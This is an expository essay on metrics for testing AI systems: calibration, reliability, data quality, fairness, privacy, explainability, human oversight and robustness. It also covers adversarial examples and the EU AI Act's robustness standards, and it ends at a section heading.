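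Most classifiers output a probability, and the developer chooses the cut-off above which that probability counts as an alarm. For a classifier that detects disease, lowering the cut-off catches more cases but also raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every cut-off, which is useful for comparing models. But a released product normally uses one cut-off, so the pass mark should apply to the results at that cut-off.

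### Calibration

A model's probabilities need their own test if people act on them, for example by sending only uncertain scans to a specialist. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen, so about 70% of the scans it gives a 70% chance of disease should show disease.

An accurate model can still be poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that modern networks were worse calibrated than older ones, even though they made fewer classification errors. It also found that dividing a trained model's raw scores by a constant was often the most effective remedy.

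The usual metric is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) credits to Naeini and colleagues. The tester needs labelled inputs and the model's probability for each. The tester sorts the predictions into bins by probability and, in each bin, compares the average prediction with the share of cases that turned out positive. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

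ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |share of positive cases in bin − average predicted probability in bin|

Suppose the scan model gives a 90% probability of disease to each of its 65 alarms and 1% to each of the other 935 scans. Disease is present in 45 of the 65 (69%) and in 5 of the 935 (0.5%). The gaps between predicted and actual rates are 20.8 and 0.5 percentage points, and their average, weighted by number of scans, is 1.8 points. The average is small because most of the scans are easy ones with a small gap, but the model is overconfident by 21 points on exactly the scans that clinicians will act on.

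A model that gives every scan a 5% chance of disease is useless, but it has a perfect ECE of zero because 5% of the scans do show disease. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives this weakness as a reason to use other metrics, including the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none). Lower scores are better, so the Brier score correctly ranks the scan model (0.022) above the useless one (0.048).

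The ECE also depends on the size of the test. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), a model whose calibration stays the same gets a lower ECE as the number of cases grows. Chance variation within the bins inflates the gaps, especially in small tests. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that even a perfectly calibrated model therefore gets a positive value. Changing the number of bins can also change the result, so a threshold for ECE means little unless the tester fixes both the bins and the sample size. Better estimators help, but *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) points out that, for the squared version of the error, no method can guarantee a good estimate from a finite sample without assumptions about the model.

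### Reliability and availability

Reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Availability is the share of scheduled time during which it is ready for use. Testers can calculate both from a log of operation:

Mean time between failures = operating time / number of failures

Availability = uptime / (uptime + downtime)

A scan reader that runs for 2,000 hours, crashes four times and spends 20 hours under repair has a mean time between failures of 500 hours and an availability of 99%. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the chance of running for a time *t* without one is e^(−*t*/mean). The reader therefore has only a 37% chance of running for 500 hours without a failure, although the mean is easy to misread as a period of safe operation. To show with 95% confidence that the mean is at least 500 hours, a tester needs about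 1,500 hours without a failure.

With machine learning, the main difficulty is deciding what counts as a failure. A program that answers "healthy" to every scan may never crash, so its availability could be perfect. If wrong answers count as failures, hours are a poor unit, because the time between failures depends on how many scans a hospital reads. The scan model misses 5 patients per 1,000 scans, so it averages one miss every two days at a hospital that reads 100 scans a day and one every day at a hospital that reads 200. A failure rate per scan avoids this problem, although it still depends on which patients come in.

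Awadid and colleagues say that the mean time between failures of AI software is "tricky" to estimate, and that engineers may base the estimate on the defect rate or on experience with similar systems. They also mention researchers who measure reliability by prediction accuracy, in which case a report that lists reliability and accuracy as separate attributes would give the same measurement twice.

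### Data quality

Data-quality metrics describe the data used to train and test a model. The simplest is completeness, which is the number of items present divided by the number required. If 80 of 1,000 patient records lack an age, the age field has a completeness of 0.92. Calculating completeness requires only the data set and a list of required fields, but it only detects missing values in existing records, so a data set without any scans of children can still score 1.

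Mattioli and colleagues define a metric for correctness as 1 / (1 + *d*), where *d* is the distance between the recorded value and the true one. The score therefore depends on the unit of measurement. If a record overstates the length of a lesion by 2 mm, the score is 0.33 in millimetres (*d* = 2) but 0.83 in centimetres (*d* = 0.2), so the same error could fail a threshold in one unit and pass it in the other. Awadid and colleagues acknowledge that many data-quality metrics "still lack a sound foundation".

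Representativeness means that the data match the conditions of use, so the tester must quantify those conditions. Suppose 60% of scans in the operational design domain come from one type of scanner and 40% from another, but a data set of 1,000 scans has 700 from the first and 300 from the second. A chi-squared test adds up (observed − expected)² / expected for each category. Here the total is 41.7, which exceeds the usual limit of 3.84 for two categories, so the data set fails.

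The total grows with the size of the data set as well as with the mismatch. The same 70/30 split among 20 scans gives 0.8 and passes, while a harmless 59/41 split among 50,000 scans gives 20.8 and fails. A limit on the mismatch itself, such as five percentage points, is a better threshold. If the records don't include a characteristic, such as skin colour, no test can show whether the data set represents it.

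### Fairness

Fairness metrics compare a model's results across groups of people, or across individuals who differ only in an attribute such as gender. The group metrics mostly reuse the confusion matrix. Testers calculate it separately for each group, for which they need to know who belongs to which group. Suppose the 1,000 scans come from two groups, and the disease is more common in group A:

| | Group A | Group B |
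|---|---|---|
| Scans | 500 | 500 |
| Patients with disease | 40 | 10 |
| Patients found | 36 | 9 |
| False alarms | 10 | 10 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Share of scans flagged | 9.2% | 3.8% |
| Precision | 78% | 47% |

Equal opportunity means that recall is the same in both groups. The metric is the difference in recall, which is zero here, so the model passes. Demographic parity means that the model flags the same share of each group. The shares differ by 5.4 percentage points, so the model fails any strict threshold.

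The two conflict because of how the flagged share arises:

Share flagged = recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)

If recall and the false-alarm rate are equal across groups but the disease is more common in one of them, a useful model must flag that group more often. To reach parity, the developer could make the model flag 27 more scans in group B or 27 fewer in group A. The model misses only one patient with the disease in group B, so at least 26 of the new alarms there would be false. Only 10 of the alarms in group A are false, so if 27 were removed, the model would no longer flag at least 17 patients with the disease.

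For a disease that really is more common in one group, equal opportunity is clearly the better choice. The choice is less clear in hiring or lending. If past discrimination affected who was labeled a "good" employee, equal opportunity would reproduce that discrimination, because it measures recall against those labels. This is the best argument for parity. The choice depends on whether the tester trusts the labels, which is a matter of judgment.

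Small groups are the other main weakness. Group B has only 10 patients with disease, so one more missed case would lower its recall to 80%. The 95% confidence interval for 9 out of 10 runs from about 60% to 98%, and a test of this size could easily miss a serious difference between the groups. McCormack and Bendechache add that fairness metrics lack standard benchmarks. They describe one exception, the Alternate World Index for loan approval, which comes with suggested levels of acceptable fairness.

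### Privacy

A model can reveal information about the people in its training data. The usual test for this is membership inference, in which a tester plays the attacker and tries to tell from the model's outputs whether a particular record was in the training set. This often works because models tend to be more confident on examples they were trained on. Membership alone can be sensitive. If every scan in a training set came from a cancer clinic, learning that someone's scan is in it reveals that they went there.

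The tester needs some records that were in the training set and similar ones that were not. A common metric is the attacker's advantage:

Advantage = share of members identified − share of non-members wrongly identified as members

An attack that picks out 300 of 500 members but also 200 of 500 non-members has an advantage of 20 points, and everyone it names can still plausibly deny being in the data. An attack that picks out 25 of 500 members and no non-members has an advantage of only 5 points, but it exposes 25 people almost with certainty. A tester should therefore also report how many members an attack finds when it makes almost no false identifications. Even if an attack fails in testing, a better one may appear after release.

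Differential privacy limits every possible attack. It is a property of the training procedure, here called *M*. Take any two data sets, *D* and *D′*, that differ in one person's record, and any set *S* of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

In words, adding or removing one person barely changes the probability of any result. The number ε sets how much change is allowed, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. For membership inference, this means the share of members identified is at most e^ε times the share of non-members wrongly identified, plus δ. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker who wrongly identifies 1% of non-members can identify at most 2.7% of members. With ε = 8, the limit is almost 3,000%, so it does not constrain the attacker. A claim of "differential privacy" is therefore close to meaningless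 without the value of ε.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by adding random noise during training, which tends to reduce accuracy somewhat. The evidence for the privacy guarantee is a mathematical proof plus a check that the training code follows it. An auditor can't confirm ε by testing the finished model, although a successful attack can disprove a claimed value.

### Explainability

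Explanations of image classifiers often take the form of a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the answer. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration have proposed four criteria for judging them. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, define these as follows:

- consistency: similar inputs produce similar explanations
- plausibility: the explanation matches what a human expert would point to
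- fidelity: the explanation matches what the model really used
- usefulness: the explanation helps a person do the task

Plausibility and fidelity can conflict. Suppose a model separates sick from healthy patients using patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap that highlights the background has low plausibility but high fidelity, and it would alert an engineer that the model is badly flawed.

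Lago and colleagues tested two heatmap methods for explaining a model's output on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. When they changed the radiation dose or rotated the image, the heatmaps changed noticeably even though the model's accuracy stayed stable. An explanation can therefore be less robust than the model it explains. Lago and colleagues set no thresholds, leaving them to be justified for each application.

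Fidelity is the most commonly calculated of the four criteria, and it has several formulas. Some methods explain a complex model *f* by fitting a simple model *g* that imitates it around one input. For these methods, fidelity is the average of (*g*(*x′*) − *f*(*x′*))² over nearby inputs *x′*, where zero is perfect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes deletion, a common test for heatmaps. The tester removes parts of the input in order of their supposed importance and records the model's prediction after each step. If the heatmap is right, the prediction falls quickly, so the area under the prediction curve is small. The test needs no human labels.

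But a removed pixel has to be replaced with something, such as black, grey or random noise, and this choice can determine the result. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared over 15 heatmap methods on more than 2,000 images and found that the ranking changed considerably with the replacement. The paper also proved that this happens even for a linear model, which multiplies each pixel's value by a weight and adds up the results. For example, if one pixel has weight 2 and value 0.1, and another has weight 1 and value 0.9, setting each to zero changes the output by 0.2 and 0.9, so the second matters more. Adding the same noise to each changes the output twice as much for the first pixel, so the first matters more. A developer could therefore choose a replacement that favours the method they already use.

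Insertion, the reverse test, adds the important pixels to an empty image. Its rankings were more stable, but Picard and colleagues don't consider this reassuring because about 80% of the score came from images very unlike the training data. The model's responses to such images are a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

If several metrics all measure fidelity, their results should at least agree. *DocXEval* (2026), which tested explanations of models that read documents, found strong agreement among several fidelity metrics, but two others showed no correlation with the rest. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested such metrics more directly, using language models' written explanations. They edited models so that the reason for an answer was known. One copy stored the fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both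 copies answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but an explanation that mentions law is faithful only to the copy that stores her as a lawyer.

A good metric should score the faithful explanation higher, which guessing would do half the time. None of the seven metrics beat guessing in all eight combinations of four tasks and two models, and the most dependable one did so in five. This is slightly weaker evidence against the metrics than it appears, because ties counted as failures, which pulled metrics with only yes-or-no scores towards zero, and a check suggested that many of the edits for one task had not worked. Still, a developer has little reason to rely on any of these scores to decide whether a system passes.

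A perfect fidelity metric still wouldn't show whether faithful explanations help people understand a model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 participants. Each saw wavy curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, with a heatmap that was meant to mark the peak or valley that decided the class. The researchers had created the data, so they knew the right explanation and could make the heatmap exactly 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct by shifting it sideways. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 new curves, where guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

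| Correctness of the heatmap | Average share of right predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

The correctness of the heatmaps clearly affected how well participants predicted, but the effect was not proportional. The difference in performance between 100% and 85% correctness was too uncertain to confirm, and there was no meaningful difference between 70% and 55%, probably because participants were already close to guessing. With fully correct heatmaps, some participants predicted very well while others stayed near chance, and only 14 of 51 could name the pattern that the AI used. At 70% correctness and below, nobody got more than three quarters of the predictions right.

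This makes a poor fidelity score a good reason to reject an explanation, but even with a high score there is a large chance that the user has learned nothing. The participants were not experts and the task was artificial, so radiologists might do better with scans. However, the link between fidelity and understanding is probably weaker in practice, because the researchers knew how correct each heatmap was, while a developer has to estimate it with metrics such as deletion.

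Asking users for their opinion is not a good substitute. Awadid and colleagues suggest questions such as whether users would find an explanation useful. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), Shymanski, Brue and Sen use an assistant that teaches chess to argue that most explanations raise satisfaction, whatever their quality. In the study by Baer and colleagues, participants' ratings tracked their performance only when the heatmaps were fully correct. Automated metrics matched human ratings only weakly, even in combination, in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), which studied explanations that describe what would have changed the answer.

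The better test is whether an explanation makes clinicians more accurate or faster. Lago and colleagues suggest measuring this by having clinicians do the task with and without the explanation. Because such trials are expensive, they recommend first checking consistency, plausibility and fidelity on stored data and dropping explanations that fail. For engineers looking for faults in the model, however, fidelity is much closer to the goal itself, because they need to know what the model actually used.

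### Human oversight

Human oversight works if people notice when a system is wrong and step in soon enough. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) proposes figures that a hospital could take from its logs, such as average review time per case and the override rate (the share of AI outputs that a reviewer changes). It presents them as a starting point that still needs validation.

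The override rate is hard to interpret by itself. The scan model is wrong on 25 of 1,000 scans. A reviewer who corrects those 25 has an override rate of 2.5%, and so does one who changes 25 correct answers and leaves every error in place. A low rate could also mean either that the model is very accurate or that the reviewer has stopped checking its answers.

A trial with real operators solves this problem, because the organisers know which outputs are wrong. They can then calculate two rates:

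Error detection rate = wrong outputs corrected in time / wrong outputs shown

False override rate = right outputs changed / right outputs shown

The organisers also need a comparison with operators who work without the system, because its mistakes can make people perform worse, and a test of the model alone would miss this effect. Lago and colleagues cite a study of lung cancer detection on chest X-rays in which readers performed worse when researchers gave them deliberately incorrect computer marks.

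The main weakness of an oversight trial is that errors are rare in normal use. The scan model misses a patient once in 200 scans, so a trial with 100 misses would take 20,000 scans. Organisers can save time by adding extra errors, but an operator who sees an error in every tenth scan is probably more alert than one who sees them at the normal rate. The trial would then overstate how well oversight works in normal use. The result also depends on the operators' training and workload, so it may not apply to a hospital with half the staff.

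### Which attributes are easiest to test

An attribute is easy to test if the tester has a right answer to compare with and good evidence that the metric tracks the attribute. By that standard, a reasonable ranking from easiest to hardest is:

| Rank | Attribute | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Availability, and reliability against crashes | A log and a clock are enough, and time has the reference quantity that metrologists ask for |
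| 2 | Accuracy | The formulas are standard and the right answers are known, but the tester must choose the metric and the mix of inputs |
| 3 | Calibration | It needs the same labels as accuracy, but the usual metric depends on bins and sample size |
| 4 | Fairness | The formulas are mature, but they need group labels and larger samples, and some of them conflict |
| 5 | Data quality | Gaps are easy to count, but representativeness covers only the characteristics that someone recorded |
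| 6 | Privacy | Attacks can reveal a leak but can't rule one out, and a guarantee requires a special training method |
| 7 | Human oversight | Success is easy to define, but trials are expensive and apply to particular operators and workloads |
| 8 | Explainability | The metrics often disagree, and a high score does not mean that people understand the model |

Some of these rankings are debatable. Privacy would rank near the top for a developer who trains with a small ε, because the proof also covers attacks not yet invented. Fairness would rank lower for a system whose labels are disputed.

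Explainability ranks below human oversight because researchers still disagree about what makes an explanation good, whereas an operator either catches an error or does not. This is so even though a deletion test takes minutes and an operator trial can take months. If an explanation is meant to help operators catch errors, the tester can measure that directly by comparing how many errors they catch with and without it.

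## Why robustness is tested early, and the case against

Testing robustness early usually means testing it as soon as a model is trained, before slow evaluations such as trials with operators and before anyone uses the system in the field. It can also mean testing robustness before accuracy, which is much harder to defend.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

The best-known reason comes from an experiment on image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues took images and searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a particular wrong answer. If *x* is the image, *r* the change and *l* the wrong answer, they looked for the *r* that minimises

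*c* × |*r*| + loss(*x* + *r*, *l*)

The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the network becomes more confident in the wrong answer, and *c* sets the balance between the two.

Szegedy and colleagues found altered images that fooled every network they studied, including ones that did well on ordinary test images, and people could barely tell the altered images from the originals. Many of these images also fooled networks with a different design or different training images, so the fault didn't come from one unlucky training run. Others had already attacked learned models. For example, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi and colleagues, 2004) studied ways to evade spam filters. Szegedy and colleagues showed that the problem also affected deep networks, and they introduced the name "adversarial examples".

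The experiment showed that a network can score highly on a test set and still give different answers to two images that look the same. Until then, it was natural to assume that an accurate network would not do this. Robustness therefore has to be tested separately from accuracy.

### The practical reasons

An accuracy figure is of little use if accuracy drops sharply after a mild change. Bayram and Ahmed (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production*, argue that accuracy may not fully capture how well a system does its task, for example when the system is not robust to change. Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025), in its guide for developers, describes one aim of robustness as preserving the accuracy achieved in development, especially on inputs that are within the system's domain but absent from its training and validation data.

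Bayram and Ahmed also narrow trustworthiness to robustness for their survey, but mainly because their field, running models in production, has more to do with performance than with ethics or law, so their choice is not evidence that robustness matters more than fairness.

Some robustness tests also need no labelled answers. AESIA's guide uses the example of a system that sorts reports into genuine and false ones. The tester copies existing reports, changes 5% of the words at random, and checks whether the system's output stays much the same. If the changes don't affect the right answer and the system gives two different answers, at least one must be wrong. Software engineers have used the same idea since the 1990s, under the name metamorphic testing, for programs whose correct output nobody knows. AESIA doesn't say that avoiding labels is a reason to test early, but that is a strong inference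 from how the test works, because labels are often the slowest and most expensive part of a test.

Robustness is also tested early because engineers can do it before they have any field data. For example, they can add artificial rain to stored images before any car drives with the camera. This explanation is also partly an inference. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) come closest to stating it in *Lost in Vagueness*, where they write that benchmarks can help establish initial trust in a system before deployment.

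Finally, methods and standards for testing robustness already exist. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, with an overview of methods in Part 1 and mathematical methods in Part 2. Part 3, on statistical methods, was in its final ballot until 27 April 2026, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The claim that this availability leads people to test robustness early is an inference. AESIA makes a narrower claim, that engineers check local robustness more often than global robustness because local robustness is easier to specify.

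### The legal reason

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the wording in its guide, *Article 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*. Recital 75 calls technical robustness "a key requirement", but recitals only explain a law and create no duties.

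The developer of a high-risk system must show that it meets these requirements before placing it on the market, so the developer can't wait for field experience to test robustness. But Article 15 lists accuracy and robustness together and sets no order for testing them. The law is therefore a reason to test robustness before release, but not a reason to test it before accuracy.

The Act also uses "robustness" broadly. Recital 75 covers errors, faults, inconsistencies and unexpected situations, and suggests mechanisms that let a system stop safely when it leaves its set limits. Showing that blurring an image leaves the output unchanged would cover only a small part of this. Article 15 deals with adversarial examples under cybersecurity, so testing a system against them counts towards a different requirement from testing it against rain.

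The dates have changed. In May 2026 the Council and the Parliament adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the standards that developers needed were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

| Date | High-risk systems to which the rules apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Those in the uses listed in Annex III, such as education, employment and law enforcement |
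| 2 August 2028 | Those built into products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I |

Cars and aircraft are an exception because the Act does not apply Article 15 to them directly, even though Annex I lists their safety laws. Instead, the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. For the invented sign reader, the binding test would come from vehicle type-approval.

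### The European standard for robustness

Article 15 contains no metrics or thresholds. The EU leaves those to harmonised standards, which are voluntary, but a system that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies responsible, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

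The original plan was to cover accuracy and robustness together in Part 2 of the AI trustworthiness framework series (prEN 18229-2). The German standards institute, DIN, gives 15 May 2025 as the project's start date in its *AI trustworthiness framework*. ETUC reported that by February 2026 the working group had reviewed the last objections and was about to send its final draft to the Commission, the step before a public enquiry.

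The joint part had disappeared by July 2026, when Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed Part 2 as "Transparency" and included no part on accuracy or robustness among the major projects. Two new projects began on 4 August 2026, DIN's Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness, but DIN lists no draft of either. According to the European Parliament, the only harmonised standard published by October was the one on quality management.

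None of these project entries gives a reason for the split. The Commission had asked for accuracy and robustness as separate items, numbers 6 and 7 in its request, as StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* shows. This may explain the split, but not why it came in 2026, because the request already had this form when the joint project began. Outsiders can't easily find out the reason. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission told a complainant that it could not share the committee's minutes broadly with the public. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

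The change can mislead developers. AESIA's December 2025 guide tells them to expect Part 2 to be the foundational standard for accuracy and robustness. DIN's entry for the new draft of Part 2 still has "Accuracy and robustness" in its title, but the abstract is about transparency, so someone who ordered it by title would probably get the wrong document.

The start of Part 5 and the December 2027 date are 16 months apart. The quality management standard took about nine months from the end of its public enquiry to publication, after national members first rejected the draft and sent 1,288 comments. If Part 5 needs as long, its enquiry has to close by about March 2027. This is possible because the drafting group can presumably reuse text from the joint draft, but the schedule leaves little room for another delay.

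### Accuracy and data quality come first

The most basic objection to early robustness testing is that testers can't say how far performance has dropped without first knowing how the system performs under standard conditions. Tamponi and colleagues write that evaluating robustness assumes a fully trained and tested system whose performance under those conditions is already established.

Data quality can be checked even earlier than robustness. Bayram and Ahmed write that an algorithm's robustness is usually tied to the quality of its data. If a training set contains no pictures of wet signs, an engineer can discover this by counting, while a rain test would reveal the gap later and with more work. Some systems also fail without being deliberately stressed. The sign reader that missed almost half the signs in construction zones did so on ordinary footage.

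A system can also be robustly wrong. A reader that answers "50" to every sign keeps its output the same in rain, fog and darkness, so its stability is perfect. No source is needed for this objection, because it follows from the definition of stability. Real models show a milder form of it. Suppose the invented sign reader sees 1,000 images, first as they are and then with slight blur:

| | Same answer after blur | Different answer after blur | Total |
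|---|---|---|---|
| Right before blur | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Wrong before blur | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

A test without labels would show 94% stability and at least 60 errors, one for each changed answer. It would miss the 80 images that the reader gets wrong both times, which are most of its original mistakes. With labels, the tester could report that the reader is right both before and after blur on 86% of the images, which is a much better figure to set a threshold for.

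This objection is a good reason not to test robustness before accuracy, or to accept stability in place of accuracy. It also limits the advantage of tests without labels, which can expose a bad model but can't show that a model is good. But it doesn't justify delaying robustness tests until after the operator trials.

### Robustness may only be convenient

People may also choose robustness because it is easy to quantify. An engineer can rotate an image by five degrees and count the changed answers in an afternoon, whereas finding out whether operators catch the system's mistakes takes months. AESIA lends support to this explanation by remarking that local robustness gets more attention because it is easier to specify. It also acknowledges that a guarantee about the tested samples does not extend to others.

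Convenience is nevertheless a good reason to run a test early. Suppose a company has three evaluations, and a model that fails any of them goes no further:

| Evaluation | Length | Chance that a model fails | Length / chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy test | 2 days | 40% | 5 |
| Robustness test | 3 days | 30% | 10 |
| Operator trial | 60 days | 20% | 300 |

If the failures are independent, the company saves the most time by running the evaluations in increasing order of the last column. Testing accuracy, then robustness, then operators takes 2 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.7 × 60 = 29 days on average. Starting with robustness takes 29.6 days, and starting with the operators takes 63.

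A quick test is worth running early as long as it rejects a reasonable share of bad models. If every model passed the rotation test, running it would only add three days. Suspicion about convenience is most useful at the final decision, because a test's convenience does not justify giving its result more weight. For example, twelve robustness scores give a developer no evidence about human oversight if it has not run an operator trial.

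### Small changes may miss the failures that happen

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues argue that most work on defences against adversarial examples had studied abstract games with no link to a specific security problem. Researchers typically assumed an attacker who could alter an image only by a tiny amount, but few real attackers have that restriction. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. Wind also knocks signs over, so the car needs a way to cope with missing signs even if nobody attacks it. A proof that tiny pixel changes cannot alter the model's prediction would not help in either case.

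The original experiment supports this view. Szegedy and colleagues compared their altered images of handwritten digits with images that had random noise added. The network got every altered image wrong but about half of the noisy ones right, even though the noise was much stronger than the alterations and people could hardly read the digits. The altered images caused failures that would almost never occur by chance, so they are a poor guide to how often a camera will fail in ordinary bad weather.

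The changes that matter also differ between systems that look alike. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of networks that detect disease in medical images:

| | Kidney cancer in tissue slides | Tuberculosis in chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| What might go wrong | Someone manipulates the images | Patients differ from those in the training data |
| Test | Six kinds of attack, each at three strengths | Training on images from a hospital in Shenzhen, testing on images from the United States |
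| Metric | Ability to separate sick from healthy before and after, plus the share of successful attacks | Ability to separate sick from healthy before and after |

If the tuberculosis researchers had run only the six attacks, they would have had no direct evidence about American patients.

This objection is best read as an argument for better perturbations, and Gilmer and colleagues themselves ask for tests based on realistic threats. A tester can start from the operational design domain and choose the rain, glare and dirt that the camera will encounter. Tests against deliberate attacks remain necessary where someone has a motive to attack, because attackers look for the rare failures that tests with random noise miss. But the objection does hold against reporting one score for tiny pixel changes as "the robustness" of a system. A bad score on those changes is a reason to investigate, but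 a good score is only weak evidence that the system will work in rain.

### Are general standards too vague?

Testers who accept all the reasons for testing early still need to know what to test, and Tamponi and colleagues argue that European standards will not specify this. They criticize "horizontal" standards, which apply to every kind of AI system in every sector. They split the problem into two questions.

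One question is which aspect of performance has to hold up, or "robustness of what". A filter that selects safe videos for children needs high precision, because showing a harmful video is worse than hiding a harmless one. A system that detects shoplifters may need high recall instead. A standard that only asks for performance to "remain stable" would let each developer pick the metric that drops least. The other question is which changes the system must withstand, or "robustness to what". The answer depends on the system's use, its data and the type of model.

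Tamponi and colleagues also point to conflicting instructions. The Commission's Joint Research Centre wanted a small number of horizontal requirements that were still "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for specific uses, which they consider hardly feasible. In its formal request, the Commission asked for at least a range of technical options, with guidance on applying them. Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for shared terms, standards for each domain that list the relevant perturbations, and a repository of test methods that developers can add to between official updates.

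They wrote before the robustness project restarted, but later evidence mostly supports them. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the new Part 4, on accuracy, as "not specific to any particular sector". Part 5 belongs to the same series, so it will probably be just as general. Part 3 of ISO/IEC 24029 still covers only neural networks.

Two things weaken the criticism. First, a general standard can require a developer to state the perturbations, their strength, the metric and the threshold before testing, and to justify each from the system's intended use. An inspector could check this without a separate standard for every domain, although a developer could still choose to test in light rain and give a plausible justification. Second, narrow rules can also be vague. The EU's rules for speed assistance cover a single function and set exact thresholds, but they don't define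 "heavy rain" numerically. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) also attributes part of the difficulty to the technology itself, citing AI's stochastic behaviour and its dependence on data. Splitting the standards by sector would remove neither.

Until Part 5 is in force, developers have to choose their own perturbations and thresholds and justify them to whoever assesses the system. They do so without the legal presumption that a harmonised standard would give them.

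## What exactly is claimed when a system is called robust

A robust system keeps its level of performance when conditions change. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, the December 2025 draft of Part 3 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series, defines robustness more broadly, as maintaining performance "under any circumstances". Nobody can test a system under every circumstance, and no camera can read a sign behind a parked lorry, so a developer who calls a sign reader robust has to mean that it keeps its performance under a narrower range of conditions.

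The draft therefore requires an organisation to write down the intended domain and the unusual circumstances it will test. Some methods also require it to state the expected response. For the invented sign reader, the domain could be roads in one country with rain up to 10 mm per hour, and the perturbation artificial raindrops covering up to 5% of the image. The expected response might be that the displayed limit stays the same, that its probability changes by no more than ten percentage points, or that the display goes blank and warns the driver. These are three different claims, and the same system could pass one and fail another.

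### Local robustness and distance

The most common exact claim concerns a single input. Let *F*(*x*) be the model's answer for the input *x*, and let ε be a distance limit. The model is locally robust at *x* if

for every *x′* with distance(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε, *F*(*x′*) = *F*(*x*)

One *x′* with a different answer disproves the claim. The claim is hard to check because it covers every *x′*. In a 28 × 28 grayscale image, letting each pixel go up one level, go down one level or stay the same already gives more than 10³⁷⁴ images. Testers therefore have to rely on a sample or a mathematical proof.

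The claim also depends on how the tester measures distance. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, list the usual measures, including these three:

- the largest change to any single pixel (written L∞)
- the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes (L2)
- the number of pixels that change, or Hamming distance (L0)

An image of four pixels in a row, where 0 is black and 1 is white, could have the values 0, 0.9, 0 and 0, which show a bright line in the second position.

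| Change | New image | Largest change | Euclidean | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel gets brighter by 0.1 | 0.1, 1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 |
| A grey speck appears | 0, 0.9, 0.4, 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| The line moves one pixel to the right | 0, 0, 0.9, 0 | 0.9 | 1.27 | 2 |
| The line disappears | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

A limit of one changed pixel allows the speck but not the brightening, while a limit of 0.1 on the largest change does the opposite. More seriously, the last two rows show that the blank image is at least as close to the original as the shifted one by all three measures. Any limit wide enough to allow a one-pixel shift would therefore also require the model to give the same answer when the line is gone. Distance limits thus work much better for noise than for movement.

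The limit is also hard to interpret without the size of the image. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) used a Euclidean limit of 1.58 for 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits. This limit allows two black pixels to turn white, or all 784 pixels to change by 0.056 each. In an image with a million pixels, it would allow each pixel to change by only 0.0016.

A tester can avoid both problems by describing the perturbation directly. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) defines a brightness perturbation as adding the same number to every pixel, and a translation as moving the image by some number of rows and columns and filling the gap with black. The tester sets a range for each number, and the model is locally robust if its answer stays the same across the whole range. This makes it easy to allow a shift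 of up to one pixel without also allowing the blank image.

### Why the global version fails

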